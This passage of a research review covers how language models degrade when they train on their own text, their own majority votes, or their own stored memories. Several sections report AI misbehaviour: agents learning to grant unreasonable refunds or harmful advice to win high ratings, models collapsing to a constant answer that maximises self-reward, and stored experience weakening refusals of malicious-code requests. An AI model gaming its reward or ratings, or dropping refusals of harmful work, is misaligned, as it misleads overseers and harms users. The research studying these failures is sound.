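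In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved a model's answers by training it on failed attempts. For each problem, they trained a small add-on to Qwen3-4B on eight attempts by various language models, all with wrong final answers. The model then answered the problem afresh. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 69.5% of the problems right, compared with 32.9% for the best method that put the attempts in the prompt instead. Letting the model reason for longer without seeing the attempts did about as well, at 71.7%.

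This method has two protections that the long streams lacked. The researchers trained the add-on in advance so that such updates would lead to correct solutions, and the updated model's answer wasn't used for another update.

### Reading bad text and learning from it

Freezing the generator broke the loop but also kept the text varied, so it remains unclear how repetitive text harms the model once it exists. The text could distort the model's predictions while it remains in the attention window, or weight updates on it could do lasting harm.

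Luo and colleagues separated the two effects by recording a degraded stream and feeding it to another copy of the model, which had adapted to different books. The copy first processed the recording without updating its weights. The researchers then restored its starting state and fed it the same tokens again, this time keeping the updates.

| Treatment of the same recording, 125 million weights | Loss above the control (nats) |
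|---|---|
| Reading only | 1.606 |
| Reading and learning | 3.874 |
| Extra harm from learning | 2.268 |

Some of the harm comes from having the text in the context window, which it will soon leave, and some comes from the weight updates. The second copy hadn't written the recording, so a model can be damaged by bad text it didn't produce. At 3 billion weights, learning from the recording added 0.193 nats to the effect of reading it, and the average was positive for every book that supplied a recording and every book used to test its effect.

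### What one update does

Those losses build up over many updates. To measure the effect of a single update, Luo and colleagues copied the model just before it. Both copies processed the same chunk, but only one kept the update. The researchers then compared the copies' losses on that chunk and on a new passage of real text, at four points in the stream and for models with three different histories. A negative number means that keeping the update lowered the loss.

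| Earlier updates on generated text | Effect on the chunk it learned from | Effect on new real text | Effect on new real text at chunk 1 | The same at chunk 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, from its own text | −0.035 | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.113 |
| Discarded | −0.137 | +0.005 | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| Kept, from a frozen model's text | −0.145 | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.001 |

On average, every kind of update made the model better at predicting the chunk it had just trained on and worse at predicting real text. So a falling training loss isn't evidence that an update has helped, just as an image classifier's falling entropy isn't evidence that its labels are right.

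The comparison also rules out a large fixed penalty for each update. The penalty for the first update was about the same whether the model later kept or discarded its updates. It grew only in the closed loop, about eighteenfold by the 97th chunk, and a few streams accounted for most of the large late losses. By then both the weights and the text had changed, so this test can't show how much each contributed to the growth.

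### How far does the result extend?

The models in the text experiments are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the damage had no simple relationship to size. It was worst at 760 million weights and mildest at 3 billion. Luo and colleagues trained the two smaller models themselves but used a released version of the largest, so the difference may come from training rather than size. They also excluded two books that the larger models predicted suspiciously well, perhaps because those models had already trained on them. The results aren't enough to predict how a model with hundreds of billions of weights would behave.

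All the text experiments used old books, and the test passages came from the same books as the openings. Code or conversation might give different results. The loss on real text also doesn't measure whether a model remembers what it wrote earlier, and that memory is one reason to use test-time training.

The long stretch of uninterrupted writing is also artificial, because in many uses a user's message or a document would arrive much sooner. Luo and colleagues found that regularly adding real text prevents most of the harm. However, Tandon and colleagues point to long chains of reasoning as a practical case in which models write at length without new input.

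### Agents that train on their own steps

An agent working through a long task accumulates text that mixes its own reasoning and actions with the results it receives from its environment. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied test-time training in this setting. In one example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in which an agent types commands and receives descriptions of what happened, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin. With its weights frozen, it picked the bars up and put them down again until it ran out of steps. Test-time training therefore didn't cause the repetition, but training on such steps can strengthen the habit. Wang and colleagues call this the repeated self-training loop.

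Their method updates a small add-on every five steps and gives less weight to text that the agent has already trained on. If a three-token sequence has appeared f times in earlier updates, its tokens get the weight

1 / (1 + f), but never less than 0.05.

A new sequence counts in full, and one that has appeared three times counts a quarter as much. The agent can therefore still learn a new object's name inside an otherwise familiar sentence. In the soap task, the agent using this method went to the bin instead and finished in 14 steps.

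Wang and colleagues tried training on the agent's own reasoning and actions, on the latest observation, or on a summary of progress. These are the ALFWorld success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded 50.7% of the time without any training:

| Text used for updates | All tokens count equally | Repeated tokens count less |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning and actions | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| Observations | 51.0% | 55.5% |
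| Summary of progress | 52.1% | 54.3% |

Reducing the weight of repeated tokens gave a higher average than ordinary training in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of text. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, including the one for the agent's own text in the table. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the method raised success from 35.6% to 38.4% for the same model and from 57.8% to 62.7% for one with 27 billion weights. Wang and colleagues don't report results for ordinary training on SWE-bench Lite, so we can't tell whether the treatment of repeated tokens caused those gains.

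Ordinary training did little harm in these tests. Across the nine combinations, it changed the ALFWorld success rate by between −0.7 and +3.1 percentage points. Luo and colleagues got a much worse result on the same benchmark with Qwen3.8-27B. Without updates, the model completed 86.8% of 134 unfamiliar tasks. When it kept every update on its own actions, two of three runs completed no tasks.

The main difference is probably how long the updates lasted. Wang and colleagues discarded the add-on after each task, which allowed at most ten rounds of updates in ALFWorld, while Luo and colleagues kept the changes across 274 tasks. Luo and colleagues also multiplied the size of each update by 8 or 16, so their test was harsher than normal use. Still, their result shows that a model much larger than those in the text experiments can fail in a closed loop.

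Luo and colleagues found a less obvious failure in an online shopping test. Qwen3-4B fully met the shopper's request 16.0% of the time before training, but only 10.5% after 900 rounds of learning from its own actions. Its average score, which gives credit for partial matches, still rose from 0.33 to 0.44. When the model learned from actions chosen by a frozen copy instead, its rate of fully met requests reached 18.0%.

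Repetition is an imperfect guide to what a model should avoid learning. Qwen3-4B's text in the long streams was already highly repetitive with updates switched off, yet its loss on real text didn't rise. Luo and colleagues also tried giving repeated tokens less weight in the smallest TTT-E2E model's streams. This reduced the harm more than shrinking updates at random did, but 54% of it remained.

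## What happens when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Training a model on all of its own text reinforces both its good and bad habits. Majority-vote reward is more selective. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often. Developers usually train models to reason by using verifiable rewards, which a program grants when the final answer matches a known one or when code passes its tests. Voting provides a reward for the many questions that have neither a known answer nor an automatic test.

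Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the following procedure:

1. The model writes 32 responses to each of 16 maths questions. Each response ends in a final answer.
2. For each question, a program counts the final answers and picks the most common one.
3. Every response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
4. An update to the weights makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
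5. The changed model answers the next 16 questions, and its new responses decide the next votes.

If 20 of the 32 responses agree, the average reward is 0.625. Each agreeing response then scores 0.375 above the average, and each of the others scores 0.625 below it. If all 32 agree, every response gets the average reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Here "majority" means the most common answer, even if only five responses give it.

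The method can work because a vote is often more accurate than a single response. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. Single responses were right 18.5% of the time, while the most common of 64 answers was right 50.3%. Training on votes can teach the model to reach in one attempt answers it would otherwise find only by voting.

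### How the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this reward does to a single question. In each round, training aims for the highest value of

average reward − b × distance from the current model.

The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses, and b sets how much the distance counts. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. This requires reward − b × ln(new / old) to be the same for every response, so the new probability of a response is proportional to

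old probability × exp(reward / b).

Responses with the leading answer have a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If p is the leading answer's share of the probability, its odds therefore grow by a fixed factor:

new p / (1 − new p) = exp(1/b) × p / (1 − p).

With b = 1, the odds grow 2.72-fold in every round. Suppose the leading answer starts with a share of 40% and the runner-up with 35%:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
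|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Runner-up | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. The runner-up started only five percentage points behind, but three rounds almost eliminate it, even if it is correct.

He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share tends to 100% if the same answer wins every vote and each update moves the model at least a fixed fraction of the way to that round's optimum. The first assumption is reasonable when each vote counts many responses, but with only eight, the winner could easily change from one round to the next in a race as close as the one above.

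The compounding also depends on the penalty measuring distance from the latest model. If it measured distance from the original model instead, the share in the example would stop at 64% no matter how many rounds followed. But this fixed anchor has little effect if b is small. Shafayat and colleagues used b = 0.001, which makes exp(1/b) equal to exp(1000), so the optimum of even a single round would put the share near 100%.

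Real training is slower because each round takes only a small step towards the optimum. He and colleagues trained a model on one maths problem at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. In one of four tests, the leading answer's share rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50. The leading answer stayed the same in all four tests.

They also trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward based on low entropy instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

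### Rise and fall

Early results across a whole training set can look very good. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of maths problems, once with votes and once with the true answers. Voting did about as well as the true answers on two of the collections. With all three, training on votes had, at its peak, roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate competition problems.

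The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems and was harder for the model. Training on votes at first raised accuracy as quickly as training on true answers, but accuracy with votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Training for more than two passes through one of the other two collections also led to a collapse.

As accuracy on DAPO fell, the model's self-assigned reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. Its responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Giving the same answer every time wins every vote, which earns the highest possible reward. Solving every problem correctly would earn the same reward but is much harder to learn.

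He and colleagues checked whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the batch size, the number of responses, the sampling randomness and the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions. This test used one small model, and other models collapsed much earlier or much later, so 1,000 steps isn't a general limit.

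*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), gives an example of the final state. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with votes as the reward, improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it answered 0 to every question. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. Both responses still ended with 0 and received the full reward.

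This is a degenerate collapse, because the final answer no longer depends on the question. But the model retained some knowledge of science, since the correct results still appeared in its reasoning. In the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, the reasoning had also become incoherent.

Some runs ended differently. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, improved at both maths and science when rewarded by votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths even though its reward rose.

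Wrong labels alone don't explain the collapses. Shafayat and colleagues also had the original model vote once on every DAPO question and trained on those fixed labels. Many of the labels must have been wrong, but training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as live voting. As with the frozen text generator in the previous section, breaking the feedback loop removed most of the danger, even though the training data was still machine-made.

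Rahman and colleagues tested wrong labels more directly by replacing the true answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answers, the kind of mistake that a vote would produce. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama's performance on maths, and Qwen's on less familiar problems about graphs, suffered once half the labels were wrong.

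### Why do wrong votes often do so little harm?

Wilson and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model learning from bad labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes that were right for only about a third of the questions. After 20 steps, its single responses to the hardest MATH-500 problems were right 37.4% of the time, twice as often as before.

The model also corrected some of its majority answers, which the one-question calculation can't explain. At the start, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those, almost none of which resembled a training question. Resampling alone would have changed about 7% of the wrong majorities, but 20% changed. Only three of the 68 initially right majorities became wrong.

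All questions share the same weights, so one update combines the effects of every question in a batch. Wilson and colleagues found that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, each question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to that question. In the first batch, there were 76 questions with a wrong vote for which training on the vote could be compared with training on the true answer. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

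He and colleagues saw a similar transfer between questions. They trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. In each case, the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right.

A wrong vote therefore matters mainly through its effect on other questions. Wilson and colleagues separate the update that the votes produce into two parts:

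vote update = (1 − s) × true-answer update + misdirection.

Here s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the useful step missing from the update based on the votes. Misdirection is the part of that update at right angles to the useful step. Shrinkage mostly slows training, while misdirection moves the model in a different direction.

How large the misdirection becomes depends on how the errors add up. Two updates have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose B questions each contribute an update of length 1, and ρ is the average cosine between pairs of them. The length of their sum is

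√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)).

If ρ is zero, the length grows with the square root of B, so 100 updates add up to a length of 10. They would add up to 100 if they all pointed the same way. With any positive ρ, the length eventually grows in proportion to B.

Correct updates in Qwen3-4B-Base had an average cosine of about 0.022 on questions where the model's usual majority was right. For voting errors, the average was below 0.0005, about the same as for random rewards. Even 0.022 is enough for the correct updates to outweigh the errors in a large batch. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total correct update for a batch in which 30% of the questions have an error of length 1 at right angles to the useful step.

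| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated to each other | Errors aligned as strongly as the correct updates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47% | 49% |
| 64 | 35% | 42% |
| 256 | 21% | 35% |
| 1,024 | 11% | 31% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% |

Coherent errors, like the one-sided mistakes in the two-cluster classifier, have about the same effect as unrelated errors in a small batch. As the batch grows, unrelated errors almost disappear, but coherent errors shrink only to a certain level, however much data is added.

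### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Randomly flipped rewards are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each reward has a probability ε of being flipped, a right response earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 60% as long and points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they applied the same rule to every question, counting the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. The table gives the cosine between the resulting update and the update from rewards based on the true answers.

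| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These estimates are for a very large batch. Some slightly exceed 1 because they are corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions. The same share of mistakes left the direction intact in one version and nearly destroyed it in the other. At 30%, the shared rule pushed the model slightly away from the right answers.

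The model's own votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses, but the errors behaved like random flips, with a cosine of 0.997. Across five models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights, the estimate was 1 within the margin of error. It was slightly lower, at 0.98, for a separately trained reward model that tended to prefer the same kinds of response on every question.

These comparisons cover only questions to which the model gave both right and wrong responses, which for Qwen3-4B-Base were 164 of the 256 in the batch. If every response to a question is wrong, training on the true answer gives no update, but a vote can still reward one of the wrong answers. Including such questions raised the misdirection from 43% to 75% of the length of the true-answer update, although the estimated direction for a very large batch hardly changed.

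### Small differences over many steps

Even when votes and true answers give almost the same update, the trained models can end up different. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, one with each kind of reward. After 20 steps, they compared the copies on all of MATH-500:

| | Gain in single-response accuracy | Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers |
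|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 74.7% |
| Trained on votes | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Trained on true answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Voting achieved most of the improvement in single responses but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. It mainly taught the model to give the majority answer more reliably. In a shorter test, doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't eliminate the gap, so the misdirection within each batch probably isn't the cause.

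Another possible cause is that errors add up from one step to the next. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors at nine consecutive steps and found an average cosine of 0.03 between them, compared with 0.40 for the true-answer updates. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. By the formula above, an average cosine of 0.03 would make the shared part of the error outweigh the rest after about 34 steps. This projection is rough because it assumes the alignment stays the same as the model changes.

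The experiment ran for 26 steps of 256 questions each. The model saw about as many questions as Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO-trained model had after 400 steps, but it made far fewer updates. The vote-trained model's responses became much more varied after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues didn't analyse that phase. They also trained only Qwen models, which are an unusually favourable case, since earlier research found that they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

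A model can still collapse later in training even though its errors cancel out early on. Once 0 becomes the most common answer to many different questions, each of those votes pushes the model towards answering 0 more often. Because these errors all push in the same direction, a larger batch won't average them out. This is a likely explanation for the collapses, but it is untested because the runs by Wilson and colleagues ended before any comparable breakdown.

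Small batches may also make a collapse more likely. In three of the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the part of the true-answer update that questions share became larger than the question-specific part at 37 to 66 questions per batch. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per batch. In experiments by He and colleagues, the collapse came sooner with smaller batches, but these also meant more updates per round, so weaker cancellation across questions may not be the reason.

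Fixed labels can prevent the runaway loop, but they can also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues took the model after 20 steps and relabelled its responses with the original model's votes. These were nearly as accurate as the current model's votes (33% right compared with 35%), but produced only 63% of the useful step, compared with 98% for the current votes.

### Would more votes help?

A majority vote over a model's responses can pick a wrong answer because the model usually gives that answer, or because a small sample happened to favour it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more responses fixes only the second problem.

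Take a question with two possible answers, and let q be the chance that one response is right. The probability that a vote of m responses differs from the model's true majority is at most

exp(−2m × (q − 0.5)²).

The sampling error therefore shrinks exponentially as m grows. If q is below one half, however, the vote converges on the wrong answer:

| Responses in the vote | Chance that the vote is right if q = 60% | Chance that the vote is right if q = 40% |
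|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A near-unanimous vote is stable, but it can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a biased majority generally can't be detected without outside evidence.

Increasing the number of responses has had mixed effects. When Wang and colleagues increased the number from 16 to 64 on 83 competition problems, the labels fluctuated less and the model improved more steadily. In experiments by He and colleagues on DAPO, a larger number made models collapse sooner. Both results make sense if voting over more responses strengthens whichever answer is ahead, although the two sets of experiments also used different models and questions.

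Wang and colleagues found a clear case of a biased majority when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition. Agreement among the model's responses rose to nearly 100%, while the share of correct labels stayed close to zero and accuracy eventually fell from 0.8% to zero. At the starting accuracy, at least three in four groups of 32 responses would contain no right answer. Even training on the true answers would therefore have given no update for most questions, leaving little correct signal to outweigh the errors.

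This was an extreme case. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary majority-vote reward on 30 combinations of five models and six sets of questions. It raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and ended in collapse in three. They then tried a method that makes smaller updates when a vote is close. It prevented one of the three collapses, but not the two on the 2025 AIME problems. Because the method only reduces the influence of close votes, it offers no protection when the model agrees with itself on a wrong answer.

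## What happens when an agent learns from its own record of experience?

An agent can learn from its own judgments even if its weights never change. A program saves what the agent did and shows it to the agent again later:

1. A new task arrives, and the program looks up the most similar tasks in the agent's memory.
2. It adds those records to the prompt.
3. The model carries out the task with the records as a guide.
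4. The program saves the new attempt, or a lesson drawn from it, for later tasks.

The memory in this closed loop can hold raw records of actions and results, or lessons a language model writes from them, such as rules or reusable procedures.

Memory often helps agents considerably. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The models succeeded 40.6% of the time on average without memory and 53.5% with raw records of their earlier attempts. The largest gain was on the household tasks, where Gemma-4-31B-it went from 72.7% to 96.0%.

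But memory can make an agent fail at tasks it could already do. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed a particular stored item, which was usually wrong.

### Copying past mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents follow retrieved records closely. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, including any mistakes.

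The experiments tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The table shows success rates under four rules for saving new attempts.

| Attempts saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
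|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the third did about the same either way. The best rule relied on fresh ground truth, which an agent in ordinary use often lacks.

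Xiong and colleagues measured how far stored errors spread by running a second version of the driving agent, which retrieved the same examples but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The agent using its own records did worse from the start, and the gap kept growing when it saved every record or only those a language model approved. When it saved only records that passed a check against the true answers, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better than the version with correct paths.

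Deleting bad records also depends on a good judge. One rule removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. When those results were scored against the true answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model scored them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's mistakes led to useful records being removed. Deleting rarely used records was safer. It shrank the memory by at least 60% in every test and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

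### One mistaken lesson, round by round

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct played both the agent and the customer. The agent's prompt listed how often each action, such as explaining a policy or giving a refund, had succeeded before. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests.

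The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

One event could have such a large effect if the agent ranks actions by their past success rate. Suppose it has explained a policy 40 times and earned a high rating 28 times, a success rate of 70%, but has never given a refund. If its first refund is rated well, refunds have a success rate of 100% and move to the top of the list for every later request. The rate stays near 100% if customers also like the next refunds. A weight update, by contrast, usually shifts behaviour only slightly, and when Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained their weights on self-generated tasks, safety declined gradually.

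The jump may look sharper than it was, because each of the ten test requests counted for ten percentage points. The ratings were also artificial. In their published instructions for a sales conversation, Shao and colleagues told the evaluator to give a high score only if the agent lied about the product. The simulation therefore shows what an agent can learn from bad ratings, but not how often real customers would give them.

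Shao and colleagues tested the same problem on seven models with 40 handwritten cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model three past successes and three past failures, then a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, no model made such a choice. In a more everyday example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a user confirms that caffeine relieves headaches and the agent saves this as a lesson.

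Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. The refund lesson, for example, could return as follows:

1. The agent refunds an unreasonable request and gets a high rating. The program saves the conversation.
2. The model reads the record and writes a lesson that refunds keep customers happy.
3. Another customer asks about the exchange policy. The agent retrieves the lesson, offers a refund and gets another high rating. The program saves this conversation too.
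4. An engineer deletes the lesson but leaves both conversations in memory.
5. The model reads them again and writes a similar lesson.

Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. To look for it, they flagged a stored lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved that lesson than on other tasks. They then traced each new lesson's ancestors, meaning the earlier lessons that were in the prompt when the agent produced the records the new lesson came from. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they had a flagged ancestor, by up to 55 percentage points. This is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove it, since hard tasks could lead to both the old and the new flags.

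A more direct comparison shows that storing lessons can do harm. In one version of the agent, the model wrote guidance for the current task and discarded it, while in the other, the program kept the guidance for later tasks.

| Success rate | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
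| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The agent kept its raw records in both versions, so old mistakes could still influence new guidance.

A wrong lesson doesn't always do much harm when an agent first uses it. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without any supplied skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between no skills and wrong skills is about one task.

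### Good records, bad lessons

Lessons can also go wrong even when every record behind them is correct. Many memory systems revise their lessons whenever new records arrive, so each version builds on the last. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

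Researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved all 19 when it drew the lessons from all the solutions together, but only 10 after ten rounds in which it updated the lessons after each puzzle. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

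Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could do during each update:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records instead | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that mistakes in them had influenced the new ones. Hiding them stops the model's earlier lessons from shaping its later ones, much as a frozen text generator did in the test-time training experiments. Accuracy was still lower than with raw records, because the model had lost useful details when it first summarised the records.

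Stronger models had similar problems when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still above its starting score. Measuring from the peak may exaggerate these declines, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended ten points below their scores without memory.

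### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Memories of ordinary work can also weaken a model's safety training. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and save strategies from them. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code.

| | No memory | With memory | With memory labelled as reference only |
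|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

In the remaining quarter of cases, the model with memory neither refused nor produced a successful attack. Telling it to treat the memories as references and decide for itself restored only part of its earlier caution.

The memories also made the prompt longer, which could itself have affected how often the agents complied with harmful requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), using agents that had gathered memories only from harmless tasks. On a set of harmful web-browsing requests, GPT-4o complied 37% of the time without memories, 51% with them, and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 17%, 22% and 17% of the time under the same three conditions, so the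 content of the memories mattered more than their length.

Zhao and colleagues explain that these records show an agent how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Retrieving more records led to more unsafe actions, and no model returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience. But part of the increase came from greater ability. In a household test, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour happened mainly because memory helped the agent format its commands correctly. Storing examples of refusals reduced harmful actions but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

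### Where do self-revising memory systems lose their gains?

Some agents go further and revise the memory system itself, including the instructions and code that determine what to save, what to retrieve and how to answer. In each round, the agent tests the current version on a set of questions, diagnoses its failures and makes a change. The program keeps the change if the score rises. These systems usually improve quickly and then level off.

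Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, studied four such methods on three tests of memory for past conversations. They recorded the result of every question under every version. A repair is a question that changes from wrong to right after a revision, and a breakage is one that changes from right to wrong. For N questions,

change in accuracy = (repairs − breakages) / N.

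A revision that corrects ten wrong answers but introduces eight new errors gets the same score as one that corrects two and introduces none. Fang and colleagues also retested unchanged versions to see how many answers changed by chance.

Some apparent gains were not real. On the LoCoMo benchmark, retesting the same version changed about 3% to 11% of the results, depending on the method. Between 50% and 96% of the accepted changes in score were within the normal variation between tests. The failures were also a poor guide to what needed fixing. One method, MemPro, was given 117 failures at the start, but only 40 came from an identifiable fault in saving, retrieving or using memories. Most of the others either disappeared on a retest or remained even when the model had the correct evidence.

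Revisions caused errors on questions they weren't meant to affect. In two of the systems, 17 of the 28 revisions aimed at the main source of failures raised the score, compared with one of the 42 aimed elsewhere. But both kinds made about 4% to 6% of previously correct answers wrong, because all questions share the same instructions and retrieval settings.

The balance also gets worse as a system improves. Let p be its accuracy, f the share of failures that a revision targets, r the share of those it repairs, and h the share of right answers it breaks. Ignoring chance,

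expected change = (1 − p) × f × r − p × h.

Suppose a revision repairs 40% of the failures it targets (r) and breaks 5% of the answers that were correct (h). If accuracy is 50% and the revision targets three quarters of the failures, it repairs 15% of all answers and breaks 2.5%. Once accuracy reaches 75% and a revision can target only a quarter of the failures, it repairs 2.5% and breaks 3.75%.

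The results on LoCoMo show a similar pattern. The figures are percentages of all questions per revision. "Chance" is the share that changed when Fang and colleagues retested an unchanged version.

| System | Repairs: early | Repairs: late | Repairs: chance | Breakages: early | Breakages: late | Breakages: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| ARC, original version | 8.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
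| MemPro | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

Across six methods and variants on three benchmarks, late revisions broke at least as many questions as they repaired in 16 of 18 cases. Many of the recorded repairs also didn't last. When Fang and colleagues tested MemPro's versions from before and after late revisions three times each, only 4 of 98 recorded repairs went from wrong every time to right every time.

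Performance plateaus rather than collapses because the program rejects revisions that lower the score. Over four runs, MemPro still finished an average of 3.8 percentage points above its starting version on questions it hadn't used for revision. When Fang and colleagues made it test each revision twice, try to undo breakages and count only stable repairs, results varied less between runs, but the average gain on new questions wasn't reliably larger.

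### Are bad memories easier to fix than bad weights?

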